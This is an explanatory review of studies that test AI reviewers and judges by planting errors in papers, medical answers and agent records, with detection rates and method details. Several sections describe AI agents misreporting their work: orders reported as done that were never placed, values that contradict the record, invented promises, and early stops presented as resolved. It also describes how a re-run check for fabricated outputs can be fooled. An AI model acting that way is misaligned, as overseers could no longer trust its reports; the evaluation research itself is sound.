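Medical journals tested their human reviewers with edited manuscripts long before anyone tested language models this way. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998) sent an invented report of a migraine drug trial, with ten major and 13 minor errors, to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 people who reviewed it found an average of about 3.4 major errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, and reviewers commented on an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 2008) gave reviewers three papers with nine major errors in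 each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of these errors in the three papers, and short training courses made little difference.

These averages count only the errors reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the rest, so reviewers may have noticed more than they reported. Testers can ask a language model to list every error it finds, which removes this ambiguity but makes the model's score hard to compare with a human reviewer's.

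### One broken claim in each paper

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. A model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, planted one error that undermined it, editing several passages if necessary to keep the rest of the paper consistent with the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025 errors and GPT-5 wrote 9,154.

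The researchers then removed the easy cases. A fresh copy of the model that had written an error checked whether the new text disclosed the mistake or repeated a known limitation of the paper, and whether the error was too obvious. Finally, it searched the altered paper for the error, and the researchers discarded every error it found. Only 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's passed all the steps, including conversion to a readable PDF. Keeping one error per paper from each model left 713 altered papers.

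The test measures whether a model can locate the planted error. The model reads the PDF and flags up to ten passages as wrong, with the most serious first. A limit on the length of each passage prevents the model from highlighting whole pages. A passage counts as a catch if its similarity to a passage affected by the planted error exceeds 0.5, or if a language-model judge decides that the two correspond. Similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of word changes needed to turn one passage into the other and n is the number of words in the longer passage. If six words need changing and the longer passage has 20, the similarity is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. Two human annotators agreed on 253 verdicts, and the automated scoring matched 246 of them.

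The table shows how often the planted error was among a model's top one, three or ten passages (k = 1, 3 or 10).

| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Passages typically returned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

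The best model missed the planted error in about six papers out of ten, even when it could return ten passages. The ranking also depends on how many passages a reader is willing to check. GPT-5 leads Gemini by 3.5 percentage points when each may return three passages and by 19 points when each may return ten, largely because Gemini usually returns only four.

The 39.1% applies only to errors that survived the filter, and the filter had a large effect. In the filter's final step, GPT-5 located 726 of the 1,358 remaining errors that it had written, or 53%. In the main test, it located only 31% of those that were left. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because in the filter the model read the paper's source text, was told that a claim had been broken and faced stricter scoring. But discarding the errors a model finds almost inevitably lowers its score. The filter may also explain why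 all five models did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's, since GPT-5 screened out far more of its own.

Human annotators rejected eight of 118 sampled planted errors because they only restated an assumption or an existing limitation. If that share holds for the whole test, a perfect reviewer would score about 93%. Xi and colleagues also did not measure false alarms on the unaltered papers, so a model that routinely questions central claims could score well whether or not those claims had been altered.

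Newer models have caught much larger shares of the errors planted in other papers. But those errors had not passed through this filter, so the scores don't measure how much models have improved on the errors in *FLAWS*.

### Errors made by deleting text

Litvak wanted the 100 errors in his ten psychology papers to cover the full range of what can go wrong in a study. He began with a list of 62 categories, partly drawn from existing checklists, ranging from statistical mistakes to overgeneralised conclusions. With so many categories, most can have only one or two examples, so the test can't give a reliable detection rate for any one of them.

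The models solved the first version at once because its errors were too basic. Litvak made the test harder over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's method required, and a sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The final score therefore depends partly on when he stopped making the test harder. His best system caught 71 errors. He reports that a University of Chicago group recovered at most 71.6% of the errors it had planted in papers from eight subject areas, though the close match may be a coincidence.

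| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
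| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made about 70 per paper, which is more than most authors or editors would want to check. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody assessed them. Litvak also warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. The middle five systems in the table each caught between 56 and 60 errors, and their order could easily change with another set of papers.

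The systems often missed different errors. The best general-purpose model missed 29 errors, of which the other general-purpose models together caught 20, and the two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, caught two more. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, unlike the repeated runs of the cardiology pipeline.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statements that its authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the successful ones.

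Deciding what counts as a miss is harder when the trap is a deletion. An altered number contradicts something else in the paper or the underlying data, but a paper without a disclosure statement may contain no false sentence. The omission is a trap only if a competent reviewer should expect the statement. A method like the one in *FLAWS* would also struggle to score such errors, because the reviewer has no wrong passage to quote. Litvak instead used a language model to compare each comment with a description of the planted error.

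He spot-checked these comparisons but did not check all 100 errors by hand, and acknowledges that a few may be wrong. He also planned and built the test with Claude, which may have raised or lowered the Claude models' results.

### What one pooled rate hides

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) sorted their planted errors by type and severity. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all more recent than the training data of the models they used. They gave the reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three altered ones. Every altered copy contained four errors, one each in a citation, a number, the mathematics and the general text. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. This gave 180 errors in the machine-learning papers and 177 in the astrophysics papers,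 one of which had too few equations.

A subtle citation error changed a figure quoted from another study, 14.3%, to 16.5%. A blatant one turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. A subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body, and a blatant one divided a whole into parts of 40% and 75%.

The audit covered 12 reviewing systems, including the authors' own, Skepthical. In Skepthical, separate modules read cited papers, check equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers with code, and several language models review the general text. The other systems included single models and Claude Code, a programming agent that can run calculations and fetch papers. Each of the other systems received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions based on Skepthical's. The table gives selected detection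 rates in percent, by error type for astrophysics and overall for both fields.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All astrophysics | All machine learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
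| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| PaperAudit detector | 0.0 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code had almost the same overall detection rate in astrophysics, but Claude Code caught more numerical errors and GPT-5.5 caught more errors in the general text. Each rate by error type is based on at most 45 errors and typically has a margin of error of about 10 to 15 points, so only the larger differences are informative.

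The pooled rate also combines errors that vary widely in difficulty. The next table shows detection rates averaged across all the systems except two small ones that caught almost nothing.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
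| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

In astrophysics, the systems were more than twice as likely to catch a subtle numerical error as a blatant citation error. Zubeldia and colleagues designed the severity levels to be comparable only within an error type, but even within the general text, the systems caught subtle errors more often than clear ones in both fields. The subtle errors included typing mistakes such as "affect" for "effect", while the clear ones included a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. The overall rate counts both equally, though an editor would care far more about the missing evidence.

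The systems detected blatant errors most often in every row. A steady rise in detection across all three levels was statistically significant only for citations in astrophysics, and for citations, numbers and mathematics in machine learning. The three best systems still caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

The choice of model had the largest effect on the results. With the same one-sentence request, the overall rates of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. Detailed instructions also helped, raising Claude Code's overall rate in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%. With them, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts to check the papers, compared with none under the one-sentence request. But the detailed instructions also told the reviewer to check for the same types of error that the testers had planted, and nobody could provide such an accurate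 list in ordinary use. A 471-word version that did little more than name these types and give brief examples produced most of the improvement.

The shorter list also had a drawback that the detection rate doesn't measure. With it, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, close to Skepthical's 70.6%, but 17.1% of its comments on the clean papers were wrong, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. It makes sense to count wrong comments instead of flagged papers, because even a clean copy may contain natural errors that a reviewer is right to mention.

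The comparison of wrong comments may favour Skepthical, because the audit used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether comments about mathematics were correct. Comments about mathematics made up half of all the comments judged wrong. Three language models voted on whether comments on the general text were correct, but they agreed only moderately on individual comments, and no human checked their verdicts.

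The detection verdicts are more reliable. One author labelled all the reviews of one paper without seeing the language-model judges' verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges counted an error as caught and the author did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 18.2% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics and 57.8% in machine learning, without opening any of the cited papers. Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers, caught 46.7% in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models' existing knowledge of the machine-learning literature is enough to detect when a paper misrepresents it. They also had Claude sort the errors by whether general knowledge of the field was enough to reject them. Claude put 14 of the 45 citation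 errors in machine learning and four of the 45 in astrophysics in that category. They estimate that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the single models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning.

Another possible cause is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine learning papers. The papers also differed in length. A detection rate measured in one field is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the reviewer and the nominal types of error are the same.

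A detector that does well on one set of traps can do poorly on another. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the PaperAudit detector, specifically to find errors in papers, using errors that language models had planted in papers from two conferences. When tested on similar errors in papers from a third conference, it caught 57.1% of them, and 63.7% of its findings matched a planted error. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, the same detector caught less than 3% of the errors in either field, including machine learning, the field of its training papers.

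The tests differed in several ways. Tu and colleagues gave the detector one section at a time, and every section contained at least one planted error, so it never had to recognize a sound section. The errors also came from the same eight categories as the training examples. Training rewarded the detector when its findings matched planted errors, which may have taught it to ignore other kinds of problems. The tests don't show which of these differences mattered most.

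*PaperAudit-Bench* also supports the explanation that the filter in *FLAWS*, rather than GPT-5's skill at writing subtle errors, made GPT-5's surviving errors harder to find than Gemini's. Its dataset has 220 conference papers, each altered by several models, with more than ten valid errors remaining per altered paper. Tu and colleagues removed failed and implausible errors but describe no step that discards errors a model can find. When they compared eight error-writing models on a subset of the papers, GPT-5's errors were the easiest to detect, with an average detection rate of 62%.

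### Whether a broken argument changes the review

A reviewer that can find errors when asked may still fail to mention them in an ordinary review. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this by breaking the logical connection between a paper's results, interpretation and claims. They then compared automatic systems' reviews of the altered and original papers. Contrary to their expectation, the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

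According to Xi and colleagues, the comparison measured how far the reviews shifted their attention to the paper's soundness. This differs from measuring whether a review names the planted error, because a review might mention a broken conclusion in one sentence and otherwise discuss the same topics in the same proportions.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers from the same dataset to measure how often reviews name the error. Each paper contained one altered finding, result or conclusion, and a system got credit if its review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The best existing system, AI-Scientist-v2, used a very large model and listed the error in 21% of cases. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt two existing systems, CycleReviewer and DeepReview, by training a small model on the same data as their own system. These versions listed the error in 2% and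 5% of cases, respectively.

These two systems nevertheless gave papers overall scores close to those of human reviewers. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, their agreement with the human average was 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.83 for AI-Scientist-v2. A system can evidently learn to predict a paper's score without learning to check the paper's reasoning, so measuring agreement with human scores cannot replace testing with planted errors.

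Fang and colleagues' system, ProReviewer, named the error in 27% of cases when running on a small model. It keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be checked. For example, it can check a claim in the introduction that a method works across many fields against the experiments, find that they cover only one field, and change the claim's status. Every weakness in the final review must refer to a log entry. ProReviewer named the error in about seven more of the 115 papers than AI-Scientist-v2 did, a small advantage that needs confirmation on a larger set.

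The log also shows that ProReviewer sometimes found and recorded a planted error but left it out of the review. Better reading would not fix these misses, because they happened when the system chose what to report. Human reviewers may also have noticed some of the errors in the medical manuscripts without reporting them. ProReviewer missed other errors because it overlooked numerical contradictions or confused the direction of cause and effect.

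Tu and colleagues did find that planted errors lowered review scores. GPT-5 gave the original papers an average of 7.27 out of 10. The average fell to 6.63 for versions with errors written by GPT-5 and to 6.41 for versions with errors by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This need not contradict Dycke and Gurevych, because papers in *PaperAudit-Bench* contain more than ten errors each. A reviewer can miss most of them and still have several reasons to lower the score, which isn't possible when the only planted error is a single broken argument.

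Tu and colleagues then added a separate error search and had the reviewer use its findings to revise the first assessment. They conclude that this makes reviews both stricter and better at telling altered papers from originals. The average scores support only the first claim. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer, the error search lowered the overall score of the unaltered papers from 8.20 to 6.81. On technical quality, where planted errors should matter most, the search narrowed the gap between original and altered papers from 0.84–0.90 points to 0.58–0.76, because it lowered the scores of the originals more.

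## Clinical answers and agent records with one planted fault

Tu and colleagues compared reviews of the original and altered versions of each paper. Researchers now build whole tests around such pairs to evaluate judges of medical answers and AI agents. This method is called paired fault injection. Its main score, paired discrimination, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

An earlier experiment shows why the clean version matters. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to plant errors in its own answers, and people checked every error. On average, the five models they tested as judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to judge worse with a scoring rubric, since the share of factual errors that left its score unchanged rose from 54% to 73%.

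However, the rubric also made the judge less likely to change its score after a harmless edit. Without the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score for 46% of the factual errors and 29% of the harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With it, the figures were 27% and 4%, a gap of 23 points. This comparison is rough because the harmless edits were in answers of every kind, but it suggests that the rubric made the judge change its scores less often without making it worse at recognising errors. Giving the judge a correct answer to compare against clearly helped, and GPT-4 Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors.

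### One wrong action in a patient's record

Ghafouri took the agents' tasks from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated record system with data on 100 patients. In a typical task, the agent looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a replacement if it is low. Two openly available models attempted these tasks and another 15 medication tasks. Too few of their successful runs included medication orders, so Ghafouri also used scripts to generate correct records. Scripts produced 56 of the 193 clean records, including 32 of the 34 with medication orders, so most of the dosing faults are in records that no agent wrote.

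The 416 faulty copies cover eight types of fault. Six openly available models judged them: two sizes each of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3, and MedGemma, a version of Gemma tuned for medicine. The judges saw the full record and had instructions to examine each step. The table compares them with the benchmark's own grader and with the rule-based checker that had helped select the clean records, with all rates in percent.

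| Planted fault | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Action on the wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Decision that contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required lab check left out | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
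| Reported value that contradicts the record | 60 | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Missing order reported as done | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All | 416 | 91 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The grader caught every fault of seven types but missed all those of the eighth, in which the agent places a correct order without looking at the lab result that should have justified it. The grader accepts such orders because it compares answers and orders with reference solutions. The checker caught all of these omissions because it has a rule for them. It missed every wrong code, and none of the rules that Ghafouri lists concerns codes.

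Combining the checker with a majority of the judges raised detection to 97% without using the reference solutions. Ghafouri doesn't report how many correct records this combination would flag. The checker can't have flagged any clean records in this test, because a record had to pass it to count as clean. So the false alarm rates in ordinary use are unknown for both the checker and the combination.

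The judges' false alarm rates ranged from 1% to 14%. The larger gpt-oss model caught the most faults, 96%, but also flagged 14% of the correct records. Its paired discrimination was 0.77, compared with 0.81 for both Gemma 3 and the larger Qwen3. The paired score counts a clean record once for every faulty copy made from it, so it can differ from the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If only one record in a hundred had a fault, just 25% of even the strongest judge's flags would be correct.

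Medical tuning didn't help. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other judges caught, and its paired discrimination was 0.73. Voting raised paired discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same faults. Voting made detection worse for values that contradicted the record. The average judge caught 49% of these faults, but a majority vote caught only 35%, because it misses any fault that most judges miss.

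In some of these misses, the judge's explanation identified the problem. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts, and nine acknowledged the contradiction between the reported value and the record. Doddapaneni and colleagues had also found explanations that mentioned an error while the score stayed the same. A pipeline that reads only the verdict loses this information.

### Faults that never reach the judge

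About three quarters of the clinical faults leave the agent's final answer unchanged. Ghafouri varied how much of the record the judges could see, with these results for the step-by-step instructions:

| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
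| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When a fault leaves the answer unchanged, a judge that sees only the answer gets the same text with or without the fault, so it can't tell the two apart. The judges did no better when the answer had changed. An answer with the wrong magnesium level, for example, looks normal to a judge that can't see the right one.

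Showing judges the agent's reasoning reduced their paired discrimination for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the planted reasoning repeated the false value and made it look better supported. The judges also saw this reasoning when they were compared with the grader and the checker, so hiding it might have improved their results for misreported values, the fault they missed most often. The instructions mattered less. When judges saw the same evidence, a general request, step-by-step instructions and a safety checklist gave results within 0.10 of one another.

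*trajectory-judge*, by Ghafouri, adapts the paired design from Mohammadi (2026) to test judges on 400 records from a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles refund requests correctly by checking the customer, the order, the refund policy and the customer's eligibility before it pays. To make a faulty record, a program changes one step and reruns the edited sequence, so that later responses are consistent with the change. The set contains 100 clean records and 50 for each of six faults. Four of the faults, such as a refund without the eligibility check, leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

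A judge that read only the request and the reply couldn't have detected faults of these four types, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them. Its paired discrimination was zero. Its flags depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 cases that the script had correctly passed to a human because of an expired return period, a non-refundable item or another customer's order. A type of fault therefore seemed easier to detect if the program had planted it mainly in refunds. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the apparent detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

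Separating faults that lead to a wrong outcome from those that don't, as testers often do, wouldn't have exposed the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults with a wrong outcome, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and 45% of the others. Subtracting the flags on the matching clean records reduced these figures to 39% and 5%. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired results separately according to whether the fault changes anything the judge sees. A program can check this before the test begins by comparing the judge's two inputs.

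The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean records when it saw every step and was told to check each one. To find out which change had helped, Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. Its paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund that was unauthorised or for the wrong amount, but it caught only six of the 50 cases where the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. Instructions mattered more here than in the clinical test, where every version had asked about the agent's conduct as a whole.

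In 50 records, the program had added an invented statement to the agent's reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge caught only nine of these (18%), even though it could see every step the agent took. The program used just four different sentences across the 50 records. The judge caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. The 18% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge detects invented promises in general, since a different mix of the same four sentences would have changed it greatly.

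A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 records, including every clean one. But in 222 of the 297 faulty records it flagged, it named the step where the program had planted the fault. Like the models that Zhang and Beheshti tested on medical notes, it could often locate an error but could not tell faulty records from correct ones.

### Planted faults and the agents' own

Both studies also examined unaltered records. Of the 587 clinical runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, the checker flagged nine, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the lab result needed to justify that decision. In the planted version of this fault, the agent places an order without the required check. An order gives a judge a reason to look for the missing lab result, whereas a record with no order may not. Ghafouri doesn't report how the judges handled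 the nine natural cases, so the judges' 95% detection rate for planted faults may not apply to them.

Mohammadi had a model handle 60 support requests and used fixed rules to find 13 faulty runs. The agent had stopped too early in all 13. The step-checking judge caught six of them, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. Every planted stop ended with a message asking the customer to wait. In the seven natural cases that the judge missed, the agent instead looked up the order, stopped, and gave an answer that sounded as if it had resolved the matter. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise rate, and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but the test should have included early stops of this kind.

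### Errors that a rubric does not mention

A rubric limits what a judge looks for. *When Rubrics Fail* measures the effect of this on medical answers, mainly with 500 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with points for good features and deductions for bad ones. A model grades the answer against each criterion, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the points available.

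The researchers planted 13 types of error in answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. Two models first had to agree that a type of error suited the answer, since a wrong dose, for example, can only be planted in an answer that mentions a medicine. A third model then made the change and listed its edits. A program checked that the change stayed within set limits and that the altered answer could be rebuilt from the listed edits. A dosing error, for example, could remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six. Finally, a judge checked that the error was clinically significant, was of the intended type and fitted the surrounding text. If an answer failed, the researchers allowed one more attempt before discarding it.

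Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, assessed a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 84% of the pairs with a plainly wrong fact or instruction, but on only 36% of those with fabricated evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis or unnecessary urgency. One planted error was an invented study cited for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it would not change the treatment, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more willing to consent. The reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so their answers don't measure how easily a reader would notice the error.

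The table compares their judgements with the rubric scores on HealthBench for nine types of error. The third column gives the share of altered answers for which a majority of three models found that no criterion written for that question addressed the error. All figures are percentages.

| Planted error | Reviewers said it could change care | No specific criterion | Original scored higher | Same score | Flawed answer scored higher |
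|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Too little urgency | 100 | 24 | 73 | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong treatment | 94 | 45 | 61 | 34 | 6 |
| Unsafe drug for this patient | 94 | 47 | 57 | 39 | 5 |
| Omitted step or warning | 94 | 35 | 34 | 56 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78 | 41 | 31 | 56 | 13 |
| Wrong dose | 100 | 72 | 20 | 69 | 12 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72 | 80 | 19 | 67 | 14 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50 | 95 | 19 | 66 | 16 |
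| Wrong threshold | 100 | 88 | 16 | 72 | 12 |

Every reviewer said that the wrong doses and thresholds could change the patient's care, but these errors usually left the score unchanged. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but it is much harder to foresee every number that an answer might get wrong.

In one of the reviewed pairs, a reply about a child's ear infection suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for pain, and the altered version instead suggested aspirin, which can cause a serious illness called Reye's syndrome in children. If the rubric gave five points for recommending pain relief and five for telling the parents when to see a doctor, both versions would score ten out of ten. An answer that recommended ibuprofen and then added aspirin would also score ten, because the addition removes nothing that earns points.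 Only a criterion that deducts points for aspirin, or for unsafe advice in general, could lower the score.

Across all types of error, the two versions got the same score in 58% of the HealthBench pairs, and the flawed answer scored higher in 11%. Some of these differences are noise, since the result changed in 13% of pairs when the same model graded the same answers again. Other graders did somewhat better, but none of the three graders compared scored the flawed answer lower in more than 41% of pairs.

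Ties were even more common on two other medical tests, at 77% on LiveMedBench and 89% on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their scores were no better overall at separating the original answers from the flawed ones. An extra criterion helps only if it addresses the incorrect fact. An answer can therefore score highly by meeting the listed requirements and still contain a dangerous error.

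The researchers added the 13 error types to the rubrics as criteria. The criterion for fabricated evidence caught 91% of such errors but often flagged real studies, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The criterion for failing to ask for more information flagged about 45% of the unaltered answers.

They also tried a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. They ran it on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score, excluding pairs where the error was a deletion. The checker identified the planted error as a claim to check in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it detected about 78% of these errors, all of which the rubric had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified that those answers were free of errors, so some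 of the flags may be correct, and the false alarm rate is unknown.

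## Two tests that show what easy traps conceal

A rubric misses errors that its author didn't foresee. A test can likewise miss a checker's weaknesses if it includes only the kinds of traps that the checker handles well, because the detection rate is then weak evidence of how well the checker catches other errors. Two papers from September 2026 give enough detail to show how this happens. One tests a program that checks whether the recorded output of an AI workflow is authentic, and the other tests a language model that looks for planted errors in academic papers.

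### Re-running a step to check its output

AI workflows often run on computers that the people relying on the results don't control. The operator could skip a step and record an invented output. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a check that anyone can do by rerunning the step on the same input.

A language model rarely gives the same answer twice word for word, so requiring an exact match would reject genuine records. The program instead converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the recorded answer and each new one. The distance is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The program accepts the record if the median distance is 0.608 or less.

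To choose this threshold, Alimoğlu had Claude Sonnet 5 answer 30 general-knowledge questions three times each. Two answers to the same question represented an honest record and its re-run, and answers to two different questions represented a false record and its re-run. Alimoğlu set the threshold using half of the questions. On the other half, it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 false ones. The re-runs must also use the same settings as the original. In an early trial, two honest answers to one question were 0.95 apart because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on.

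The main test used three kinds of record:

| Recorded answer | Correct verdicts with one re-run | Correct verdicts with five re-runs | Median distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.088 |
| Copied from an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0.967 |
| False answer to the question asked | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 0.240 |

Earlier versions of the study included only the copied answers, which Alimoğlu notes "would have supported a 100% detection claim". When a model instead wrote a confident false answer to the question actually asked, the check caught 10% of the fabrications with one re-run and 7% with five. The two figures differ by a single trial, so they don't show that extra re-runs do harm. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rates are unlikely to exceed about 26% and 22%. The paper describes no separate check that all 29 answers were wrong, and any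 correct ones would make the detection rate look slightly too low.

### Why a relevant answer passed

An embedding mainly captures what a text is about. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates this with the sentences "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic but contradict each other. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction counted as a closer match than the rewording.

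An answer copied from an unrelated question is far from every re-run because its topic is different, but a false answer to the right question can be close to one, since it mentions the same people, places and events as a true answer. In one of Alimoğlu's trials, the recorded answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. Its distance from a re-run that had them right was 0.115, barely more than the typical distance between honest answers.

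More re-runs can't solve this problem. They estimate the distance more precisely, but if the true distance is 0.24, they only confirm that it is below 0.608.

The easy fabrications had also influenced the choice of threshold. A threshold of 0.437 would have caught nine of the 29 relevant fabrications without rejecting any of the 15 honest records. But on the 150 pairs used to choose the threshold, it gave one more wrong verdict than 0.608 did, so a tester who had only those pairs would have had no reason to prefer it.

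Alimoğlu also tried setting a separate limit for each record, equal to the average distance between its re-runs plus one standard deviation. If five re-runs are 0.10 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the limit is 0.14, so a false answer at a distance of 0.24 fails. With five re-runs, this rule caught 19 of the 29 relevant fabrications and accepted all 15 honest records, but missed one of the 14 copied answers. With three re-runs, it wrongly rejected three honest records, because three distances are too few to estimate the normal variation.

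The reversed battles passed under this rule too. Re-running a step also can't expose an error that the model makes every time. The check was designed to find invented records, so a high detection rate for those would not carry over to natural errors.

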